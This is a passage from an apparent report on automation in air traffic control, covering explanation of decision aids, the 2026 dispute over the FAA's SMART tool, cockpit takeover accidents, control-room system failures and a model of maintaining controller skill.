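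The difference may lie in what the explanations contained. A statement of uncertainty, or a fact that the person can check against the situation, gives a reason to reject bad advice, while an argument for the answer mostly gives a reason to accept it. On this view, the height display helped because it would have looked the same whatever the aid had recommended. These experiments do not settle the matter for licensed controllers, because nobody has yet tested how controllers respond to a range of explanations for wrong advice in busy traffic.

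Time also limits how much the system can explain. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. In the earlier example of two aircraft meeting head-on from 40 miles apart, the controller had 26 seconds to spare, so reading one such explanation would use more than a third of the spare time.

### What regulators ask for

European guidance, set out in EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, treats explanations for controllers and explanations for engineers as separate requirements. The paper covers software that assists people and software that works in a team with them. Users should get an explanation they can understand, at the right moment and in the right amount of detail. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more, including records that let them work out afterwards what the software did.

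The paper also covers hidden failures. Developers have to define the conditions in which the software may operate, and the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within them. In the missing wind data example, the controller should therefore get a warning even if the software keeps producing clearances that look sensible. The monitor can only check conditions that somebody thought to define.

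EASA's approach gives evidence to the regulator, but not necessarily to controllers or the public. Even if the guidance works as intended, a controller might still be unable to find out how often the software failed in testing.

Philip Smith, Emilie Roth and colleagues produced human-factors guidance in 2025 for bringing AI into the FAA's systems. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among several works that warn that controllers could lose skills if they become pure supervisors. In a 1997 paper, Smith and two colleagues studied how people handled bad advice from software that helped aviation professionals plan routes around bad weather. People who saw the computer's suggestion early were more likely to choose a poor route than people who had worked out routes for themselves. Seeing the suggestion also changed how they assessed the weather.

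American agencies also have general rules on AI under a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". An agency has to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects with an independent review and train its operators properly. A dispute that began within weeks of SMART's launch is partly about whether the FAA did this.

### The dispute over SMART

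SMART recommends changes to schedules and routes but does not separate aircraft. On 9 October 2026, 18 days after the system went into use around Washington, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the government to pause it. In a letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. They had also heard from several sources that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all.

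In the letter, the lawmakers also cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review to argue that overworked staff might rely too much on the software's recommendations. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk document, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how the software performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the government had classed SMART as high-impact, what consultation had taken place with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, and what notice its representatives had received.

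A week before the letter, Representative Don Beyer, one of its leaders, said that a good conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had relieved some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the letter asked for a reply by 19 October. Democrats on the House transportation committee also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026).

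The FAA says that people make the decisions. In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities controlling the affected airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has called the SMART tool essentially "dumb AI".

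This chain is a safeguard because a bad recommendation has to get past several people, and one that did would usually cause a delay. But those people start from the software's suggestion, as in Smith's experiment, and a local manager may assume that staff in Washington and Virginia have already checked it. The controller sees only the resulting traffic. If several recommendations send more aircraft into one sector than its controller can comfortably handle, the controller may have no way to tell why.

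The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA extended the system to all 22 American en-route centres, although news reports in September had given 2028 as the target for nationwide use. The agency said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, as Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

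Those figures measure benefits, not errors. They are also small, at fewer than four flights a day. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a problem and they were typical of later ones, the record could not rule out a problem rate of about one in 60 at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for a tool whose errors mostly cause delays. The FAA may also have much better evidence from before the launch, but people outside the agency cannot assess it without seeing it.

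On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, saying they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, and asked for an answer by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

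The second letter also mentions a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA blames a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt this, but outsiders who have not seen how the systems connect can do little to check it.

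Some of the questions lawmakers asked in October would matter even if SMART had passed every test. They asked how much weight staff should give its recommendations, whether staff can override one after local managers have accepted it, and whether anybody records the result. Without records of what the software recommended, what people did and how it turned out, the FAA could not tell whether its staff were catching bad recommendations or passing them on.

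## Cockpit accidents in which crews had to take over

Airliners carry recorders, so investigators can often establish, second by second, what the automation did before a crash and how the crew responded. Writers on automation often cite Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The investigators' findings only partly support the lesson usually drawn from these accidents, that pilots who rely on automation forget how to fly.

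### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The autopilot was steering, and a linked system called autothrust was setting the engine power. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and had made one landing in the previous 30 days. The times below come from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

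| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots. | One copilot took the controls and raised the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The nose was rising towards 11 degrees. | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds, then started reading out fault messages. |
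| 31 seconds | The left speed display recovered. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing. | The second copilot had told the first several times to descend. |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began. It lasted 54 seconds. | The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The aircraft was falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain came back. |
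| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. | |

An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. According to BEA's simulation, if the pilot had left the controls alone at the start, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed height. The procedure for unreliable speeds was to hold a set nose angle and engine power. The crew therefore had little time because the pilot's own inputs took the aircraft out of its safe range in less than a minute, not because the speed readings were lost.

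BEA clearly documented a loss of awareness. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the crew never recognised the stall. The evidence on loss of skill is less clear. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and BEA wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. But BEA had no earlier measurements of the two copilots' manual flying at that altitude. The claim that years of using the autopilot had eroded their skill is therefore a later interpretation, and they may never have had the skill they needed.

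The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no message about it. The crew saw only a list of the systems that had switched off or changed mode as a result. The stall warning was also misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. Deep in the stall, lowering the nose brought the readings back and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped.

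BEA also suspected that the flight director, the pilot's steering display, had played a part. It disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed nose-up commands. BEA thought the pilot had probably followed it, but investigators had to reconstruct its position on the screen because the recorders had not stored it.

### Asiana 214

The pilots of Asiana flight 214 took over from the autopilot by choice, but they believed that another part of the automation was still working. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather with 307 people on board. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*), so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The sequence below follows *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014)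 by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency.

About 14 nautical miles out, the aircraft was slightly too high. A controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway, and they did not descend steeply enough. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because it was below the altitude set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which had been controlling the speed, then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

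At 500 feet, roughly half a minute before impact, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots and close to the correct path. But its engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. At around 200 feet, the crew noticed that they were low and slow, but they did not start to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a sea wall at 106 knots, and three passengers died.

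The automatic throttle was still on in the Asiana accident, although *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) says the pilots had "inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle". Because it was on, the pilots could more easily assume that it was still controlling their speed. A controller could make a similar mistake by taking back one aircraft from the software and assuming that the software was still keeping the others away from it.

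The NTSB named inadequate monitoring of airspeed as part of the probable cause, so the problem of awareness is again well documented. It also documented the problem of opacity when it found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained how the autothrottle and autopilot worked together. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

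The NTSB faulted the training in visual approaches given to the Asiana pilot, who was still learning to fly the 777. It also thought that more hand-flying might have helped him notice the falling speed. That is reasonable, but nobody showed that he had once flown such approaches well and had lost the ability. The crew also had time to act before the end. Asiana's rules required them to abandon an unstable approach at 500 feet, when the aircraft could still have climbed away.

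### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the 737 MAX were already flying by hand when MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), an automatic function that Boeing had not put in their manuals, began to push the nose down. The MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose further when the angle of attack was already high, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could reverse its action with a switch, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

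On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Engineers had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that the captain's control column began to shake as the nose lifted off the runway. The shaking, which warns of a stall, continued for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds the crew also had warnings that the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

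Two minutes after the nose lifted, the flaps finished retracting and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which stops MCAS, but retracted them after a few minutes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept reversing it with the switch while the first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. Had they followed the procedure for a runaway stabiliser instead, they would have cut power to the motor that moved it.

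A little over ten minutes after the nose lifted, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline mentions no briefing about how much nose-up correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter than the captain's, and the nose-down setting grew each time. He was soon pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, while the certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands. The recording ended 66 seconds after the captain's request. The crew had already had to take over from the automation, and in this second takeover the first officer had to work out what the captain had learned over several minutes of countering MCAS.

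Another crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same false reading. They noticed the stabiliser was moving by itself, cut the power to its motor and reached Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. FlightGlobal reported that KNKT thought the next crew might not have known about the trouble.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual telling crews to use cutout switches to stop power to the stabiliser motor. The pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact they seem to have restored power, and MCAS, the automatic trim system, moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

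Investigators disagreed about whether this crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian investigation concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. In comments published in 2022, the NTSB argued that the existing procedures, properly followed, would have been enough. Both sides accepted that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

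The best-documented problems with MCAS are its design and the lack of information pilots had about it. KNKT found no mention of MCAS in the manuals or the training that Lion Air's pilots received. It also said that such a function should have had a fail-safe design, The Independent reported. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator with an unwanted stabiliser movement, but without the shaking column and the speed and altitude warnings that accompanied it on the real flights. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once, but the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently.

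Pilot skill may have played a small part. In earlier years, instructors had noted that the Lion Air first officer had difficulty with manual flying and stall recovery. But those notes show problems in training rather than a skill that had faded, and more hand-flying would not have taught either Lion Air pilot that MCAS existed. Boeing later revised the manuals and training, and changed MCAS so that it acts only when both sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading, and can always be overpowered with the control column.

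### The takeovers that nobody counts

These cases show how a takeover can fail, but not how often. Investigators study crashes in depth, while a crew that copes with the same fault may not file a usable report. BEA looked for earlier flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and found 13 with enough data to study. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and nine had stall warnings. Every aircraft stayed within its safe range. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

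That result is reassuring about the pilots but worrying about the safety plan, which relied on crews applying the procedure for unreliable speeds. BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied it, and four had not identified the problem. The crews kept the aircraft steady or descended, and the readings came back. Because these flights ended well, the airlines, Airbus and the regulators did not see that crews were not using the procedure. A count of successful takeovers would have shown an excellent record until Air France 447 crashed.

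The 13 flights do not give a success rate either, because BEA chose them for their data and left out several others. They also do not show how crews handle other faults. McKenney cites an expert group on cockpit automation, which he co-chaired. The group found that pilots reduce risks "on a frequent basis" and that the aviation system depends on this. That finding fits BEA's 13 flights, but it does not include a number of successes to compare with the failures.

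The longer record looks favourable to automation. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, calculated a passenger's worldwide risk of dying in an airline accident or attack:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while airliners became far more automated, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. If automation had made crews generally unable to fly, and nothing had compensated, the risk should have gone up.

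But much else changed over the same decades. Engines became more reliable, airlines trained pilots in better simulators and taught crews to work together, and regulators learned from earlier accidents. Aircraft also gained equipment that warns of high ground and nearby traffic. This equipment is automation too, but it mostly alerts pilots and leaves the flying to them, so its success is weak evidence about software that flies the aircraft. Airlines with the newest aircraft also often had more money for training and maintenance. Because autopilots were not assigned to airlines at random, it is impossible to separate these causes using the overall trend alone.

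The total number of accidents can also fall while crews get worse at taking over. Suppose a given number of flights had ten accidents, one of them after a failed takeover. If automation prevented eight of the other nine but doubled the failed takeovers to two, there would be three accidents. Flying would be much safer, although two of the three accidents would involve a failed takeover.

Captain Ed Pooley, an airline pilot and former head of safety, wrote in EUROCONTROL's *HindSight 20* (2014) that the accident rate had stayed low while pilots' lack of competence had probably grown as a cause relative to others. He gave no figures and presented this as an impression. Testing it would require records of how often crews have to take over from automation, in what circumstances and with what result, including the many uneventful cases.

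### One aircraft or many

Frank Brenner, then head of Eurocontrol, wrote in the same issue that control centres were less automated than cockpits and that controllers still played a very active part. He expected controllers to move towards monitoring, as pilots had. If he was right, the cockpit accidents are an early warning for control rooms, although a controller who takes over has to do different things from a pilot.

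On Air France 447, the best response to the first alarm was to do very little, and some of the 13 earlier crews in similar incidents got through that way. A pilot has only one aircraft to save, whereas a controller who does little leaves a whole sector of aircraft on their last clearances. That is safe for a while only if the software has made sure those clearances keep the aircraft apart.

Pilots act directly on the controls, so a mistake takes effect at once. The Air France copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. A controller's instruction has to go through a pilot, who takes time to carry it out but may also question it. The mental demands in these accidents apply to controllers better than the hand-flying does. Like the Asiana pilots, a controller has to know which parts of the automation are still working. Like the Lion Air crew, a controller may have to pick out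 one important fault among several alarms with the same cause.

Pilots and controllers also face different deadlines. The Air France crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the Asiana crew had about half a minute after passing 500 feet. In the earlier head-on example, the controller had 131 seconds, but a controller with several conflicts would have to divide that time among them. If the controller acts too late, collision warnings in the cockpit may still prevent a crash, though in the 2002 collision over Überlingen one crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the warning.

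A takeover in the cockpit or the control room can also add to the work in the other. The Lion Air crew told controllers soon after takeoff that they had a flight control problem. Over about five minutes, while the captain was countering MCAS, the controllers gave them seven new headings. One was to avoid other traffic, and the first officer, who was reading a checklist, did not answer until the controller had called twice more.

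## What happened when control-room systems failed

When control-room equipment fails, a backup usually takes over without interrupting the controllers' work. Larger failures mostly cause delays and cancelled flights. The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is the best-known exception.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Zurich control centre, which also handled some German airspace, had planned about six hours of computer work that night to redraw its upper sectors. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes how the work put the radar into a fallback mode. Controllers could still see aircraft, but the software no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans automatically, and the visual warning of conflicts did not work. In this mode, the centre's rules raised the separation minimum from 5 nautical miles to 7. Technicians also switched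 off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephones did not work properly.

Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The other was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone when a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen, a regional airport. To guide it in, he had to move back and forth between two workstations, each with its own radio frequency and map scale. Meanwhile, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev Tu-154 were converging at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, cockpit equipment that detects an imminent collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

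| Time before the collision | Equipment and aircraft | People |
|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | The radar display went into fallback mode. | The second controller left about two minutes later. |
| 12 minutes | The direct telephone lines went off. | The controller later tried to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus and could not get through. |
| About 2½ minutes | The visual warning would have appeared, had it been working. | The controller was busy with the Airbus. |
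| 2 minutes | A conflict alarm went off at the Karlsruhe centre. | Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. |
| About 40 seconds | The two aircraft were still at the same level. | The controller saw the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 seconds | TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. | The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. |
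| 32 seconds | A loudspeaker in Zurich gave an audible conflict alert. | Nobody in the room heard it. |
| 13 seconds | Both aircraft were descending. | The Boeing's crew reported its descent. The controller had gone back to the Airbus and did not hear. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. | All 71 people on board died. |

The BFU found that the controller's order came too late to preserve the separation minimum but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Simulations by Eurocontrol specialists showed that TCAS would also have prevented it if both crews had followed its commands. The controller could not know what TCAS had commanded, because it sent nothing to the ground automatically, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. International rules did not clearly state that a TCAS command overrides a controller's instruction, and the Tupolev's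 operating manual gave priority to the controller's instructions.

Lost skill does not explain what happened. Colleagues considered the controller competent, and the BFU thought he could easily have separated the aircraft if he had noticed them earlier. He also remembered the 7-mile minimum. But he didn't know that the visual warning was off. A written notice said that controllers would be working in fallback mode but not what they would lose, and neither controller on duty had read it. The centre did not regularly train people in that mode. He was therefore relying on a screen that would not warn him of a conflict, while the Airbus and the telephones drew his attention away from the upper airspace.

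This outage was planned, which should be the easiest kind to prepare for. A technical expert and an extra system manager were in the control room, but nobody had told the controller that they could help him. BFU concluded that he could not safely do all the work that fell to him. Traffic was already light, so restricting it further would probably have helped less than keeping the second controller at the other workstation. The warning, the telephones and the second controller were all missing at once, and the centre had no other protection to replace them.

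### Two failures caused by a single flight plan

On 30 April 2014, the flight plan of a U-2 spy plane overloaded the main computer at the Los Angeles en-route centre. A U-2 flies at about 60,000 feet, far above airliners. The FAA explained that the computer processed the flight as a low-altitude one and began calculating how to keep it clear of the traffic below. The calculation used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights, and the computer repeatedly restarted.

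Controllers switched to a backup system that still showed them the aircraft, and passed flight details to other centres by telephone and on paper, according to Reuters. The FAA stopped departures towards the affected airspace for about an hour, which delayed hundreds of flights. It later added memory and changed the software to require a specific altitude for every flight plan.

A flight plan also caused the British failure of 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To extract the British part of the route, software at NATS's Swanwick centre used DVL, the code for Deauville in France, as the point where the flight would leave British airspace. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight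 appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived.

The software was designed to shut itself down in such a case so that it would not send false data to controllers. A backup copy can protect against a hardware failure, but this one had the same flaw as the primary, so when it took over, it processed the same plan in the same way and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The software had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this combination coming up.

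From 08:32 staff had to type in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, or about 8% of the 700 to 800 that the software handled in a typical busy hour. At peak times the software handled about 900. The Independent reports a lower normal rate, averaging around 400 an hour, which would put manual entry at about 15% of normal.

Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. At 60 plans an hour in total, each terminal handled one about every seven minutes. To enter 800 an hour at that speed, NATS would have needed more than 90 terminals, each with a trained operator. Its other centre, in Prestwick, also had terminals, but the staff there had not been trained to enter complete plans.

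NATS and Eurocontrol reduced the traffic instead, mainly by giving aircraft later departure times. NATS reports in its own investigation that the software was working again by 14:32 and that the restrictions ended by 18:03. About 75% of the day's planned flights operated, far more than the manual rate alone would suggest. The failure lasted only six hours, NATS had several hours of flight plan data stored, and its staff exempted flights from the restrictions where they could. No safety incidents resulted.

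However, the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, many of them for several days, and the review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Costs on that scale give managers a reason to keep a damaged system running. NATS's managers did not have that option because the software stopped completely, whereas in Zurich the radar kept working well enough for the centre to carry on.

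The British controllers still had radar and radio, and they separated aircraft in the usual way. They did not have to take over the work that had stopped. The people entering data could not keep up, but the restrictions meant that controllers did not have to handle aircraft whose details were missing.

Delaying departures takes time to reduce traffic. The restrictions described in the Civil Aviation Authority's review applied only to flights leaving the EU, Scandinavia and neighbouring regions. Aircraft from farther away, and those already in the air, kept coming. Controllers could manage this traffic with stored flight plans and working radar, but delaying departures would be a poor response to a failure that left them only a minute or two to act.

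### Losing radar and radio

Controllers had even less time to act when a telecommunications failure disrupted Newark traffic on 28 April 2025. Controllers in Philadelphia, who guide aircraft into and out of Newark airport, near New York, lost radio for about 30 seconds and radar for up to 90 seconds. They could do little in that time except try to restore contact. The aircraft continued on their last clearances, which under ensured separation are meant to keep them apart even when controllers can't intervene. The crews' own lookout and TCAS provided further protection.

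The radar went dark again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May. Several controllers had taken trauma leave after the April failure, so fewer people were handling the traffic. The FAA then limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and to 34 of each afterwards. These limits reduced the number of aircraft that would be in the air during another failure.

Shorrock and Straeter give two older examples of what people did in the first minutes. At the Seattle en-route centre in January 1999, a routine test interrupted the power for less than a second, but the radar displays took 45 to 75 minutes to return. Controllers used paper strips and an emergency radio with its own wiring, and restored a limited service within a few minutes. In Sydney in July 2000, the main and backup power both failed during the evening peak. The power was off for about two minutes,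 and the computers took another ten to restart. Pilots talked to each other by radio and flew holding patterns fixed in advance.

In both cases, people relied on simple fallbacks that did not need the failed computers. The Seattle controllers could still instruct aircraft, but at a reduced rate. In Sydney, pilots took on part of the work and had a prewritten plan to follow. Neither example shows controllers handling normal traffic from memory.

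Later failures have mostly led to the same response:

| Date | What failed | How the authorities responded |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Radar at NATS's Swanwick centre, for about 20 minutes | Switched to the backup and restricted traffic |
| 19 September 2025 | Data lines serving controllers in Dallas | Held or slowed flights to the city's two main airports |
| 4 January 2026 | Most radio frequencies in Greek airspace | Halted or restricted flights for several hours |

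Airlines cancelled more than 150 flights after the British failure and hundreds after the one in Dallas. None of the three failures is known to have caused an accident. They are not a fair sample, because a fault that a backup covers within seconds rarely makes the news. The early-morning loss of radar at a European centre, mentioned earlier, lasted 100 seconds and led to no restrictions. Still, when a failure was large and lasted more than a few minutes, the authorities nearly always reduced traffic.

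### What control-room staff told Eurocontrol

Shorrock and Straeter interviewed 31 people for their Eurocontrol report, 30 at three European centres and one at a fourth, and set one interview aside. Only nine were working controllers. The others were mostly supervisors, managers and engineers, so the interviews are better evidence about procedures than about how it feels to take over at the radar screen.

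The report calls restrictions on traffic disruptive but "very effective" at keeping the service safe. When the flight data system fails at one centre, managers first stop all new traffic from entering its airspace. They call every available controller back to the control room. Controllers then work in pairs, with one instructing the aircraft while the other writes paper strips and calls other sectors. Once this is working steadily, managers let traffic back in gradually and watch for controllers who are becoming overloaded.

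Going back to automation can be as demanding as leaving it. The computers need data on everything that changed during the failure, and controllers have to move from handwritten strips to electronic ones while aircraft are still flying. The centre may need to stop new traffic a second time for this. Even after engineers repair the link, full recovery may have to wait until late at night, when few aircraft are flying. A plan that covers only the failure therefore leaves out a second period of heavy work.

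Small gaps in preparation caused trouble too. After one centre lost 60 communication lines, controllers could not easily call nearby airports, because they had always used speed-dial buttons and did not have the full numbers. Traffic was light, and the centre got through the six-to-eight-hour outage. The Zurich controller had a similar problem. He didn't know about a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk, which was listed in the emergency manual and might have solved it.

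Only two of the centres had written procedures to help controllers deal with system failures, and controllers there did not always know them. Two centres gave new controllers practice with radar failures in initial training and in yearly refreshers. Another told its newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, and so did not train them for one. At a different centre, total losses had been frequent until it installed a more reliable system about two years before the interviews.

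This is Bainbridge's problem in practice. Some staff said the equipment was so reliable that they no longer had the chance to learn how to recover from failures, and would have to learn through training instead. But one centre had only just enough people to fill every position, so it was hard to release anyone for the simulator. At two centres, older controllers had learned procedural control, a way of separating aircraft without radar by using their reported positions and times, but newer controllers had not. Managers who count on that skill as a backup may lose it when the older controllers retire.

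Shorrock and Straeter found little or no objective evidence from real workplaces that long use of automation had weakened controllers' manual performance. They did not find this reassuring, because control rooms had so far automated relatively little and such a decline would be hard to demonstrate in safety-critical work.

### How far cutting traffic can help

In these cases, people kept aircraft safe mostly by reducing the work to an amount they could manage, and seldom by doing the failed computer's work at its speed. Reducing the number of aircraft is one way to do this, but simplifying the traffic can also help. In EUROCONTROL's *HindSight 20*, former controller Tzvetomir Blajev recalls losing his mental picture of the traffic in a busy sector on a day of storms, military exercises and rocket launches. The supervisor told him to keep climbs and descents to a minimum, and he gradually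 regained control. This is one person's memory of an overload, not a system failure, but it shows a step that takes effect sooner than holding aircraft at distant airports.

The cases are also limited as evidence about automation, because the systems that failed supplied flight data, radar pictures, radio contact or warnings, and none of them decided how to keep aircraft apart. The controllers had made those decisions themselves minutes earlier and practised them on every shift, so they knew the traffic and their skills were fresh. In Los Angeles and Britain, they also still had the radar and radio they needed to keep working.

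If software had been separating the aircraft, cutting traffic would still help, but it might not help soon enough. Suppose a sector holds 18 aircraft, evenly spread along routes that take 12 minutes to cross. The software stops, and the neighbouring sectors manage to hold back all new arrivals at once. If *t* is the number of minutes since the failure, then

aircraft remaining = 18 × (1 − *t*/12)

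In the earlier example of two aircraft meeting head-on, the controller had 131 seconds before they lost separation. By then about 15 of the 18 aircraft would still be in the sector, leaving the controller 105 pairs to check instead of 153. After six minutes there would be nine aircraft and 36 pairs, a much easier job, but the head-on pair would have met more than three minutes earlier.

The neighbouring controllers would also need to find room for the aircraft they were holding. If the same software had also failed in their sectors, they would be trying to take over their own traffic at the same time. In the British failure, a shared fault stopped the main system and its backup within 20 seconds. A similar fault in software that separated aircraft could disable it in several sectors at once, and controllers who had only been supervising would first have to find out which clearances it had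 already given.

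## How much practice keeps enough skill in reserve

A service provider that expects controllers to take over from software has to pay for their practice while the software is working, when practice seems least necessary. Gan and Gan treat this as an investment problem. In their mathematical model, an organisation uses people and an automatic checker to look for errors, and decides in each period how much human skill to maintain. The model is general, but in air traffic control the automatic checker could be a conflict warning, and the human skill would be spotting conflicts unaided.

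### Why a better checker leaves less skill behind

The model keeps account of skill in a simple way:

future skill = surviving part of today's skill + newly effective practice and training

People and the checker both supply evidence about whether something is wrong. Gan and Gan measure the total with d′, a standard index of how well someone can tell an error from sound work:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

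The baseline is what people can detect without special training, and is 0.25 in the illustration. If the organisation accepts false alarms in 5% of sound cases, then

share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With these formulas, extra human skill is worth less when the checker is good. The weakest checker in the illustration contributes 2.25 and, with untrained people, catches about 47% of errors. One unit of human skill raises that to 59%. The best checker contributes 16 and catches 99.1% with untrained people, so the same unit adds only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. If the checker fails, the unit raises the share caught from 13% to 30%, however good the checker was. But the checker works most of the time, so an organisation that weighs costs against expected errors will pay for less skill when its checker is better.

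The table shows the results after each checker has worked for a long time without interruption. Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and none of the percentages comes from a real workplace.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods of failure | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
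| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

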